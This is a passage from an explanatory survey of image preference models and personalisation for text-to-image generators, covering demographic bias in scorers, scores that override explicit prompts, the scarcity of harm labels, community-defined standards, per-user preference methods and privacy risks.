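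In a separate test with matched images, HPS and ImageReward on average ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". Optimising images for a higher score therefore pushes them towards White faces, whatever the prompt describes. For prompts about occupations, the scorers tended to favour women in jobs that mostly women do in the United States, and men in jobs that mostly men do. However, they also favoured men in many occupations where most workers are women, but never favoured women where most workers are men.

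Annotators' tastes can't account for all of this. CLIP has no preference training, so its bias comes from captioned web images. HPS and ImageReward changed people's race far more often, which suggests that preference training made the bias worse, although ImageReward starts from a different network from CLIP.

The direction of the gender bias varies between studies. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiments with ImageReward, more than 39% of images of women changed to images of men. In the attractive-faces study, which used HPSv2.1 and general prompts for faces, 61 of 300 images changed from a man to a woman and only 3 changed from a woman to a man. Most of the faces that changed age group in that study became younger.

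These experiments adjusted the noise for each image, but training a generator can have similar effects. In the attractive-faces study, training a small face generator with PickScore made its faces younger and more feminine, and many non-White faces became White.

### When the prompt is silent

A short prompt leaves most choices, including lighting, colours and composition, to the generator, so a default that suits most people is sensible. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue strongly against a universal aesthetic standard, but they accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, as long as the user can override them.

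Shirali and colleagues give two further reasons for a shared generator. A developer may not know which type of user is asking, and sometimes a widely accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A preference model for each user could solve the first problem, but it would need information about that user.

The argument works better for lighting than for race or gender. A user who asks for a doctor leaves both unspecified, but isn't asking for every doctor to look the same. Best-of-n selection or training can amplify a small difference in score until a common result becomes nearly the only one.

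### When the score overrides a request

A default taste does not justify ignoring what a user has explicitly asked for. Guo and colleagues tested this case with requests for deliberately unattractive images. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had a language model add two to four qualities that annotators usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Artists use all of these on purpose. Each generator made one image from each original caption and one from the altered version.

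The scorers then had to pick which of the two images better fitted the altered prompt. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, which agreed well with those of human raters (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
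| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The correct answer was usually the unattractive image, so the test mainly shows whether a scorer will ever choose one. BLIP and CLIP, which have no preference training, did best. Several of the other scorers were built from them, so those scorers could recognise the requested qualities but gave them too little weight. PickScore did as well as GPT-5-Chat, although the paper describes reward models as performing very poorly. HPSv3's result is the serious one because it was worse than chance.

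HPSv3's training data may be part of the reason. Filtering for agreement gave people with unusual tastes little chance to influence the result, and Guo and colleagues note that 89% of the annotators were aged 18 to 40.

HPSv3 was also biased against negative emotions. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, fearful or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the right picture in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

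Real photographs gave a similar result. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and similar effects, and wrote a prompt for each that included the effect. They also generated a clean image of each subject. HPSv3 scored the clean images 5.9 points higher on average, even though they lacked the effect named in the prompt. This is a large gap, since high-scoring generated images usually get about 10 to 15 points.

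About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which is lower than most modern image generators score. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. These figures are weaker evidence because scores for different prompts are not strictly comparable.

Generators trained on such scores can also fail to follow requests. Guo and colleagues tested the version of FLUX.1-dev that Xue and colleagues had trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP. For about 64% of the altered prompts, its image was no closer to the request than the one it had made from the ordinary caption. The same training had improved its score on GenEval, which tests skills such as counting objects, so a generator can improve at those skills while getting worse at making an ugly picture on request.

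This generator also produced happy faces more reliably than the original FLUX, and faces with negative emotions less reliably. On a 0-to-1 scale of how clearly a face showed the requested emotion, it scored 0.61 for happiness and 0.27 for anger, while the original scored about 0.5 for both. These differences may come partly from drift during long training against a flawed score, as well as from the annotators' taste.

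The attractive-faces study contains an even more direct conflict. The researchers asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Over 5,000 images, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 out of 1. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, but its score rose as the images moved away from the prompt.

Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with PickScore made more conventionally attractive images than the original, but its rate of following the unusual prompts didn't fall significantly. A version trained to satisfy GenEval behaved much like the original. Google's Nano Banana followed the unusual prompts well and also makes attractive images, so developers don't have to choose between the two.

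### Judgments of harm

Image preference data contain far less about harm than text preference data. Harmlessness was the criterion for about half of the comparisons in Anthropic's early dataset, and almost a quarter of the prompts in RewardBench 2 test safety. Pick-a-Pic told users to click the image they personally preferred, and the instructions for HPD mentioned aesthetic appeal, the match with the prompt and image quality. Of these early image datasets, only ImageRewardDB included harmlessness among its criteria.

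Blocking prompts and banning users did not keep harmful images out of Pick-a-Pic. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Unlike labelling, filtering also gives the preference model no examples of a safe image being preferred to a harmful one.

PickScore, which was trained on this data, performed worst when Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised images of people doing ordinary things, such as holding a phone. The share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With one generator, ImageReward also increased this share more for women than for men, so including harmlessness in the instructions doesn't guarantee a safe score.

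An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much labels for harm can matter in text. They trained preference models on different parts of Anthropic's data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A good preference model should score the safe answer higher than the harmful one.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
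|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Combining the data created another hidden context, since the model had no information about which criterion an annotator had used. For the last row, the researchers had the model output a range of possible scores and used a value near the bottom, which penalises answers that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. This works only if the training data contain judgments of harm. Most image collections have few of them, and scoring more cautiously can't make up for that lack.

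Adding such judgments raises the question of whose to use. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated how harmful 1,000 generated images and their prompts were. The raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and 20 to 30 of them judged each image. Their overall agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had chosen images that divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary images would probably be higher.

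Groups differed modestly. When people rated an image's harm to themselves, a woman's rating had a 55% chance of being higher than a man's, and a Black rater's had a 57% chance of being higher than a White rater's (50% would mean no difference). The gaps were smaller when people estimated how harmful others would find the image. Much of the disagreement must therefore be within groups, and a demographically balanced panel would not remove it.

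Small average differences can still change decisions about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else passed. Existing safety checks were also weakest in this category. Trained policy raters and two automatic classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 images. Judged against the diverse raters, they missed bias more often than sexual content.

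So far, asking a model to imagine other people's views is a poor substitute for asking those people. A small Google model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.02 with people's ratings. Telling the model which demographic group to represent raised the correlation to about 0.23, which is still low.

### Letting communities define a good image

Another approach is to ask the people depicted, or the people who will use the result. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organisations in Montreal on images of public spaces. Over two years, participants reduced 634 ideas to six criteria, including accessibility, safety and comfort, and then compared thousands of pairs of images. The researchers used DPO to train Stable Diffusion XL on these comparisons.

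In new comparisons, participants preferred the trained generator 32% of the time and the original 14%, and were neutral in about half. The trained generator's images had clearer paths and more seating, but often lacked ramps or tactile paving. This was partly because DPO needs one winner per pair. If an annotator chose one image for safety and comfort but the other for inclusivity, a majority vote discarded the inclusivity choice. People with mobility difficulties typically gave lower scores for accessibility or safety, and a single training label can't represent that difference either.

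*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) treats three disability organisations separately, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each had already collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted images to show braille displays correctly. It also wanted them to show people in education and careers, because many people assume that blind people have few prospects.

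A leader from each community rated generated images from 1 to 5, with a target of 300 images, and the researchers trained a separate vision-language model on each leader's ratings. Pairwise comparisons usually work better than ratings, but the leaders found it hard to compare images that failed in different ways. The table shows how well several scorers ranked new images, measured by Kendall's rank correlation with the leader's ratings.

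| Community | CLIP | HPSv2 | LLaVAScore | Community Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with vision impairments, Kenya | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| People of short stature, Kenya | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| People of short stature, United States | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

HPSv2 learned from hundreds of thousands of comparisons but contained almost no information about these communities' standards. A model based on a few hundred relevant ratings did better. Its lead over LLaVAScore, a vision-language model that rates how well an image matches its prompt, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so larger test sets are needed.

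The Community Scorers were also useful as filters. They kept 69% to 90% of the images that the leaders had rated well and 20% to 50% of those they had rated badly. The same vision-language model without the extra training kept 95% to 100% of the badly rated images. The scorers are not safety filters, because the researchers removed images with deformed bodies before showing the rest to the leaders.

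Each scorer represents one leader's ratings, although the leaders had first worked with their members to agree on what good representation meant. When the leader of the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments rated images a second time, the two sets of ratings were not fully consistent, with an agreement of 0.54 out of 1.

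## Can a preference model learn what one particular user wants?

The disability organisations' leaders rated hundreds of images so that a model could learn their standards. Few ordinary users will rate that many, and a preference model usually needs thousands of comparisons.

A model can fit a user's short history of choices perfectly without learning what the user wants. Suppose a model gives a weight to each of 50 visual qualities, and a user has made 30 comparisons. Unless some comparisons are redundant, some set of weights will reproduce all 30 choices, even if the user tossed a coin each time. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model will predict the next choice. The usual solution is to learn most of the model from all users' data and only a small part from each user's own.

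Researchers working on text tried this first. Some had a language model write a profile of each user, and others split the preference model into a few shared components, weighted differently for each user. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, point out that this work relied on a small number of simulated users. PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's feedback on language models, includes information about each participant, but Dang and colleagues are wary of this information because it comes from surveys. People answering a survey may describe their tastes inaccurately or give answers they think sound acceptable.

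### A user as a mixture of shared tastes

Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *PIPE*, apply the idea of shared components to images. They assume that there are K base types of user, each with its own scoring function, and that a real user's score is a weighted sum:

r_user(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + … + w_K · r_K(x, y).

Logistic regression on the user's comparisons gives the weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but with only K numbers to learn.

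In an invented example with three types, the user compares a photograph with a painting of the same scene, and the starting weights give each image an equal chance of being chosen.

| Type | Score for the photograph | Score for the painting | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes realism | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Likes strong colour | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Likes visible brushwork | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
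| Weighted total before | 1.6 | 1.6 | | |
| Weighted total after | 1.45 | 2.10 | | |

The user picks the painting. One fitting step changes each weight by the product of the step size (0.2 here), one minus the predicted probability of the choice (1 − 0.5 = 0.5), and the type's score difference. For brushwork, the change is 0.2 · 0.5 · 2.0 = 0.20. The predicted chance of the user choosing the painting rises from 50% to σ(0.65) = 66%.

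The comparison also changes predictions for other images. If the three types' scores for two new landscapes differ by −1.0, 0 and 1.5, the chance that the user prefers the second landscape rises from 50% to 61%. One comparison can have this effect because the model has already learned what each type likes from other users' data.

*PIPE* then converts the weights into an extra input for the generator, which Ryu and colleagues train with Diffusion-DPO. *Premier* (2026) also combines learned user representations linearly, but its test on the PIP dataset covered only 20 users, and another model scored the results.

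### Fitting the weights at the moment of use

In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) give each user weights on visual qualities rather than on types of user. They began with about 512 attributes, such as art styles, colour palettes and moods, and had a vision-language model mark which were present in each of 50,000 images. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, reduced these labels to 50 numbers. They then trained a scorer to produce 50 corresponding scores for any prompt and image.

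A user's weights are G + b, where G is the same for everyone and b is the user's own deviation. The software looks for the values that maximise

Σ log σ((G + b) · Δs) − γ · ‖b‖²,

summed over all users. Δs is the difference between the 50 scores of the chosen image and those of the rejected one, and γ sets the strength of a penalty on unusual tastes. With only a few comparisons, the penalty keeps the user close to the average. As evidence accumulates, the weights can move further away.

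The test covered 631 Pick-a-Pic users, with 50 comparisons from each held out. The table shows how often the model predicted those choices.

| Shared scorer | Same weights for everyone | Weights fitted to each user |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Trained further, in alternation with the weights | 69.5% | 77.1% |

Personal weights raised accuracy by about eight points over shared weights in both cases. The gain was at least 5.5 points in every group of users, including the 66 who had only 11 to 20 comparisons for training. The number of qualities mattered less, with accuracy rising only from 75.3% with 20 qualities to about 77% with either 80 or 100.

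Two features of the data may make these results better than a product would achieve. The study included only people with more than 60 comparisons, so all of them were keen users. Pick-a-Pic users also make several choices in a row for one prompt, so unless the researchers separated the comparisons by prompt, some held-out pairs probably share a prompt, or even an image, with the training pairs. Those choices are easier to predict than choices for an entirely new prompt.

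### Giving a model the user's past choices

A vision-language model can also process a user's past choices directly. PPD, a method by Dang and colleagues, gives such a model four comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected one. It then extracts the model's internal features as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user, and feeds it into the image generator through additional layers.

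Training uses the Diffusion-DPO loss, except that the generator being trained receives the user's embedding while the starting model does not. A single generator can therefore serve everyone, and adding a new user takes four comparisons and no further training. The researchers sometimes replaced the embedding with zeros during training, so the generator also works without information about the user.

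In *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025) built a scorer that takes eight of a user's past comparisons as input. They added ten "preference tokens", learned vectors shared by all users, so that people with similar histories could activate the same ones. The scorer correctly predicted 61.7% of unseen choices by Pick-a-Pic users, compared with 57.7% for a version of PickScore trained on the same data.

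Most of the gain seems to come from training the model on histories rather than from the tokens. In a harder test, the scorer had to pick the one liked image out of four. It was right 37.5% of the time with the tokens and 35.7% without them, compared with 31.4% for the best general scorer and 25% for chance. Without this training, the same vision-language model was right on 50.3% of ordinary pairs, where chance is 50%, so it couldn't use the history.

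In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed the shortage of data by simulating users. They gave more than 50,000 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet different lists of likes and dislikes, each with about fifty attributes, and generated nearly a million images for these simulated users. Their generator takes two embeddings from a vision-language model, one for the user's identity and one for their preferences, plus the features of a single image the user liked.

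Much of the personalization seems to come from that single image. When the researchers replaced its features with those from another user, a measure of similarity to the user's preferred style fell from 59.2 to 53.3. Replacing either of the other two embeddings lowered it by less than one point. The researchers swapped only one at a time, so the drops could be small because the two embeddings partly duplicate each other. But the embeddings may also improve images in general more than they adapt them to the user.

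### Ratings collected for the purpose

Pick-a-Pic's users mostly judged different images, so the dataset rarely shows two people disagreeing about the same pair. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduced PAMELA to fill this gap, a dataset of about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. Fifteen people rated each image on a sliding scale from bad to excellent, and each person rated about 365 images on average.

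The predictor uses the image, the prompt, the user's age, gender and other details, and an embedding learned for each user. A new user has no embedding, so the software builds one from 15 images that the user has rated. It averages the images' features, giving more weight to those rated highly, and finds the five training users with the most similar averages. It then blends those users' embeddings, giving the most weight to the closest users.

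For new users, the predictor ranked pairs of images correctly 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. This small lead may not come entirely from personalisation, because the predictor had trained on images from the same generators and HPSv3 had not.

Pairs that people disagree on are a cleaner test. If one user prefers image A and another prefers image B, a general scorer must be wrong about one of them, so it scores 50%. On these pairs, the PAMELA predictor scored 61.4% for users in its training data and 55.2% for new users. It can detect some individual taste, but for new users it is only slightly better than guessing.

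Many ratings were nearly tied, and when the researchers counted only clear differences, the predictor's overall accuracy rose to almost 80%. That higher figure is less relevant to steering, where the candidates are often close in quality.

The table compares the three results on unseen choices. In each case the users' own choices or ratings provided the correct answers.

| Method | History per user | General model | Personalised model | Gain |
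|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on 50 qualities | 11 or more comparisons | 69.5% | 77.1% | 7.6 points |
| Preference tokens | 8 comparisons | 57.7% | 61.7% | 4.0 points |
| PAMELA, new users | 15 ratings | 64.3% | 66.3% | 2.0 points |

The accuracy figures are not comparable between rows because the users and images differ. The gains also depend on the choice of general model. The first row is the strictest comparison because it uses the same training method with and without personal weights.

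*ImageGem* uses data from ordinary behaviour instead of ratings. It covers 57,000 users of Civitai, a website where people share images and customised generators, with 242,000 of these generators and about 5 million images. To personalise a generator, the researchers treated its adjustments as a point in a space, found the direction that separates generators matching a user's past images from those that don't, and moved the generator in that direction. They tested this on only three users, and used CLIP and a vision-language model to rank the images. Behaviour is also an ambiguous signal, because people make images for clients, jokes and experiments as well as for their own enjoyment.

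### Whether users like the resulting images

Predicting a user's choices between existing images is useful for steering a generator only if it leads to images the user likes better. Several studies report how often judges prefer personalised images, but the studies use different judges.

| Method | Compared with | Win rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD, new users | Stable Cascade | 76% in the abstract, 78% in the results | GPT-4o |
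| *PIPE* | Stable Diffusion XL | 66.2% | Not named in the abstract |
| *Personalize at Test Time* | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 63.0% | GPT-5.5 |
| *PrefGen* | Other personalisation methods | Over 63% against each | 15 design experts |
| Preference tokens | Other scorers steering the same generator | Over 79% against each | 10 experts |
| PAMELA | FLUX.2-dev with the original prompt | About 57% | The users themselves |

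PPD's high figure has two weaknesses. It comes from comparing the trained generator with the original Stable Cascade, so it includes any improvement that everyone would have liked. The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Dang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given four of a user's past comparisons, matched the user's choices 83% of the time, after they excluded pairs on which its verdict changed with the order of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right only 48% of the time when Mo, Ba and colleagues gave it a similar task.

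PPD did less well in later comparisons. Ryu and colleagues report that *PIPE* beat it 63.2% of the time. When Bai, Hu and colleagues rebuilt PPD on Stable Diffusion 3.5, it won 58.5% of comparisons against the original generator, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Their own method leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise for each image to raise the user's personal score. The personalised images scored about the same as the originals on PickScore, HPS, CLIP and the aesthetics predictor. The method's 63.0% win rate is therefore more likely to reflect individual taste than a general improvement, at least as GPT-5.5 inferred that taste from ten of the user's choices.

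Human experts don't settle the question either. In the studies of *PrefGen* and preference tokens, they judged whether an image suited a set of reference images. This measures consistency with the user's history, which may differ from what the user would choose. Mo, Ba and colleagues asked ten experts to guess real users' choices from their histories. The experts were right 57.6% of the time across 200 cases, and the scorer was right 60.5% of the time. The difference is too small to show that the scorer is better than people, but both figures show how little an outsider can infer from a user's history.

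Maerten and colleagues asked users to judge images optimised for individual tastes. They had a language model rewrite a prompt in 20 ways, scored the resulting images with the PAMELA predictor, and repeated the process up to five times, starting each time from the best version. Six users from the training set then compared images blind for 18 prompts. On an Elo scale, images optimised for the person judging scored 1,065, images optimised for one of the others scored 1,038, and images from the original prompt scored 1,016. Images optimised with HPSv3 scored 959.

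People therefore got about half of the improvement over the original even from images meant for someone else. The rest, 27 points, came from personalisation and corresponds to winning 54% of comparisons. Results from six people are weak evidence of how much others would benefit, but these six were the people whose tastes the model was meant to learn.

### What a history leaves out

A user's history may show that they like watercolours, but not that today's picture is for a technical manual. In *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) built a test from short prompts that leave much unspecified. They expanded each prompt into four versions with different styles and content, removed sets on which people were unlikely to disagree, and had participants rank the four images. On the 75 user records, seven general scorers predicted between 36% and 52% of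 choices correctly, no better than chance. The test is small, and the selection of divisive images explains some of this result.

Lee and colleagues' scorer first writes an explanation of each of the user's past choices. From these explanations and two new images, it derives criteria for that user, grades both images on them and picks a winner. They report better accuracy than existing methods. The explanations are guesses, because the user recorded choices without giving reasons. In *PIPBench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested representative methods on real and simulated users with a short prompt and a few preferred images, and found important limitations.

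Tastes also change with the task. PPD picks four past comparisons at random, regardless of the new prompt. One user's profile in the paper mentions wood grain, front grilles and large windows, evidently from pictures of vehicles, but the new prompt was for a needle-felted palm tree. Dang and colleagues suggest choosing the examples more carefully in future. *Premier* also notes that one person's preferences in the PIP dataset are often very diverse.

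Recent behaviour may be a better guide than the whole history. In *ImageGem*'s test of recommending customised generators, a method that uses the order of a user's past choices put the right generator in its top ten 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a method based on similar users. The methods also differ in other ways, so order may not explain the whole gap.

### Asking instead of inferring

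A system can also ask users what they like. *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) asks each user once to comment on a small set of images. A language model turns the comments into a list of visual attributes, which guides the image generator. Users can say why they like an image, which comparisons between images don't record, and a written list is easier to check and correct than an embedding.

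Comments take more effort than clicks, and words can be imprecise. Dang and colleagues argue that people find it easier to express visual preferences by choosing between images than by describing what they like. They also found that adding a written profile to the prompt often made the generator neglect what the prompt asked for. In Bai, Hu and colleagues' experiment, images made with an added profile beat the original generator's images 55.7% of the time, compared with 63.0% for images made with fitted weights. But a vision-language model had inferred those profiles from past choices, so the experiment tested using descriptions in prompts, not asking users for them.

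*PrefGen*'s comparison with *ViPer* is similarly indirect. On real Pick-a-Pic histories, *ViPer* scored 53.6, the lowest of seven methods, while *PrefGen* scored 76.8. But the scores came from *PrefGen*'s own scorer, and Pick-a-Pic contains clicks instead of the comments that *ViPer* was designed to use.

The stronger argument for asking users what they want is that their history may not show it. Neither the experts nor the scorer could get far above 60% from eight past comparisons, but a user who wants a watercolour can say so immediately. The missing information concerns the current request, so the system has to ask about that prompt, either in words or by offering two draft images to choose from. A general questionnaire wouldn't supply it. A preference model could help decide when to ask. If the user's weights give one style a 95% chance, the system can go ahead, but at 55% a question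 is probably worth the interruption.

### Whether personalisation narrows what people see

A generator that closely fits a user's past choices may stop showing them anything else. If the user moderately prefers paintings to photographs, training can produce a generator that makes almost only paintings, as it can with shared tastes. The user then chooses almost entirely between paintings, so their history can provide little evidence of a growing interest in photographs.

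*Foundation Encoders Are All You Need for Preference-Aware Personalization* claims that existing methods restrict creativity and diversity, partly because of inaccurate profiles. A proper test would measure the variety of images a user receives over weeks of use, and whether the user's choices narrow as a result.

Maerten and colleagues' experiments offer a small piece of evidence. They optimised the same prompt twice for each of several users, letting the language model propose different rewrites each time. One user's prompt described raw concrete walls with fig trees and hanging plants. Both runs ended with a weathered concrete wall in a mystical forest, although the prompt mentioned no forest. The researchers present this as a sign that the predictor identifies stable tastes. It also means the user would keep getting the same addition.

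Another prompt described floating mossy rocks "inspired by surrealist art", and the predictor steered the image towards photographic realism. A user's learned taste can therefore conflict with the prompt, just as a shared taste can. Users should at least be able to turn personalisation off, which in PPD means setting the embedding to zero.

### Privacy

An embedding that captures a person's taste can also help identify them. Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to work out which of 300 users had made a set of four comparisons. The right person was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. The comparisons include the prompts, so the classifier may have recognised what people ask for as well as what they like. *PrefGen*'s best embedding identified the exact user out of 300 roughly 6% of the time, about 20 times as often as chance.

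Taste may reveal personal characteristics too. When Maerten and colleagues optimised images for different age groups, those for younger people had more saturated colours. A company could use this link to estimate a user's age from their choices. If it instead used age to choose images, a new user would get images based on a stereotype until their ratings corrected it.

Bai, Hu and colleagues warn that a user's history and fitted weights may both expose sensitive information. Their method needs only 50 numbers per user, which a product could store on the user's device. Deleting the original comparisons would remove the prompts, but the weights would still describe the user's taste.
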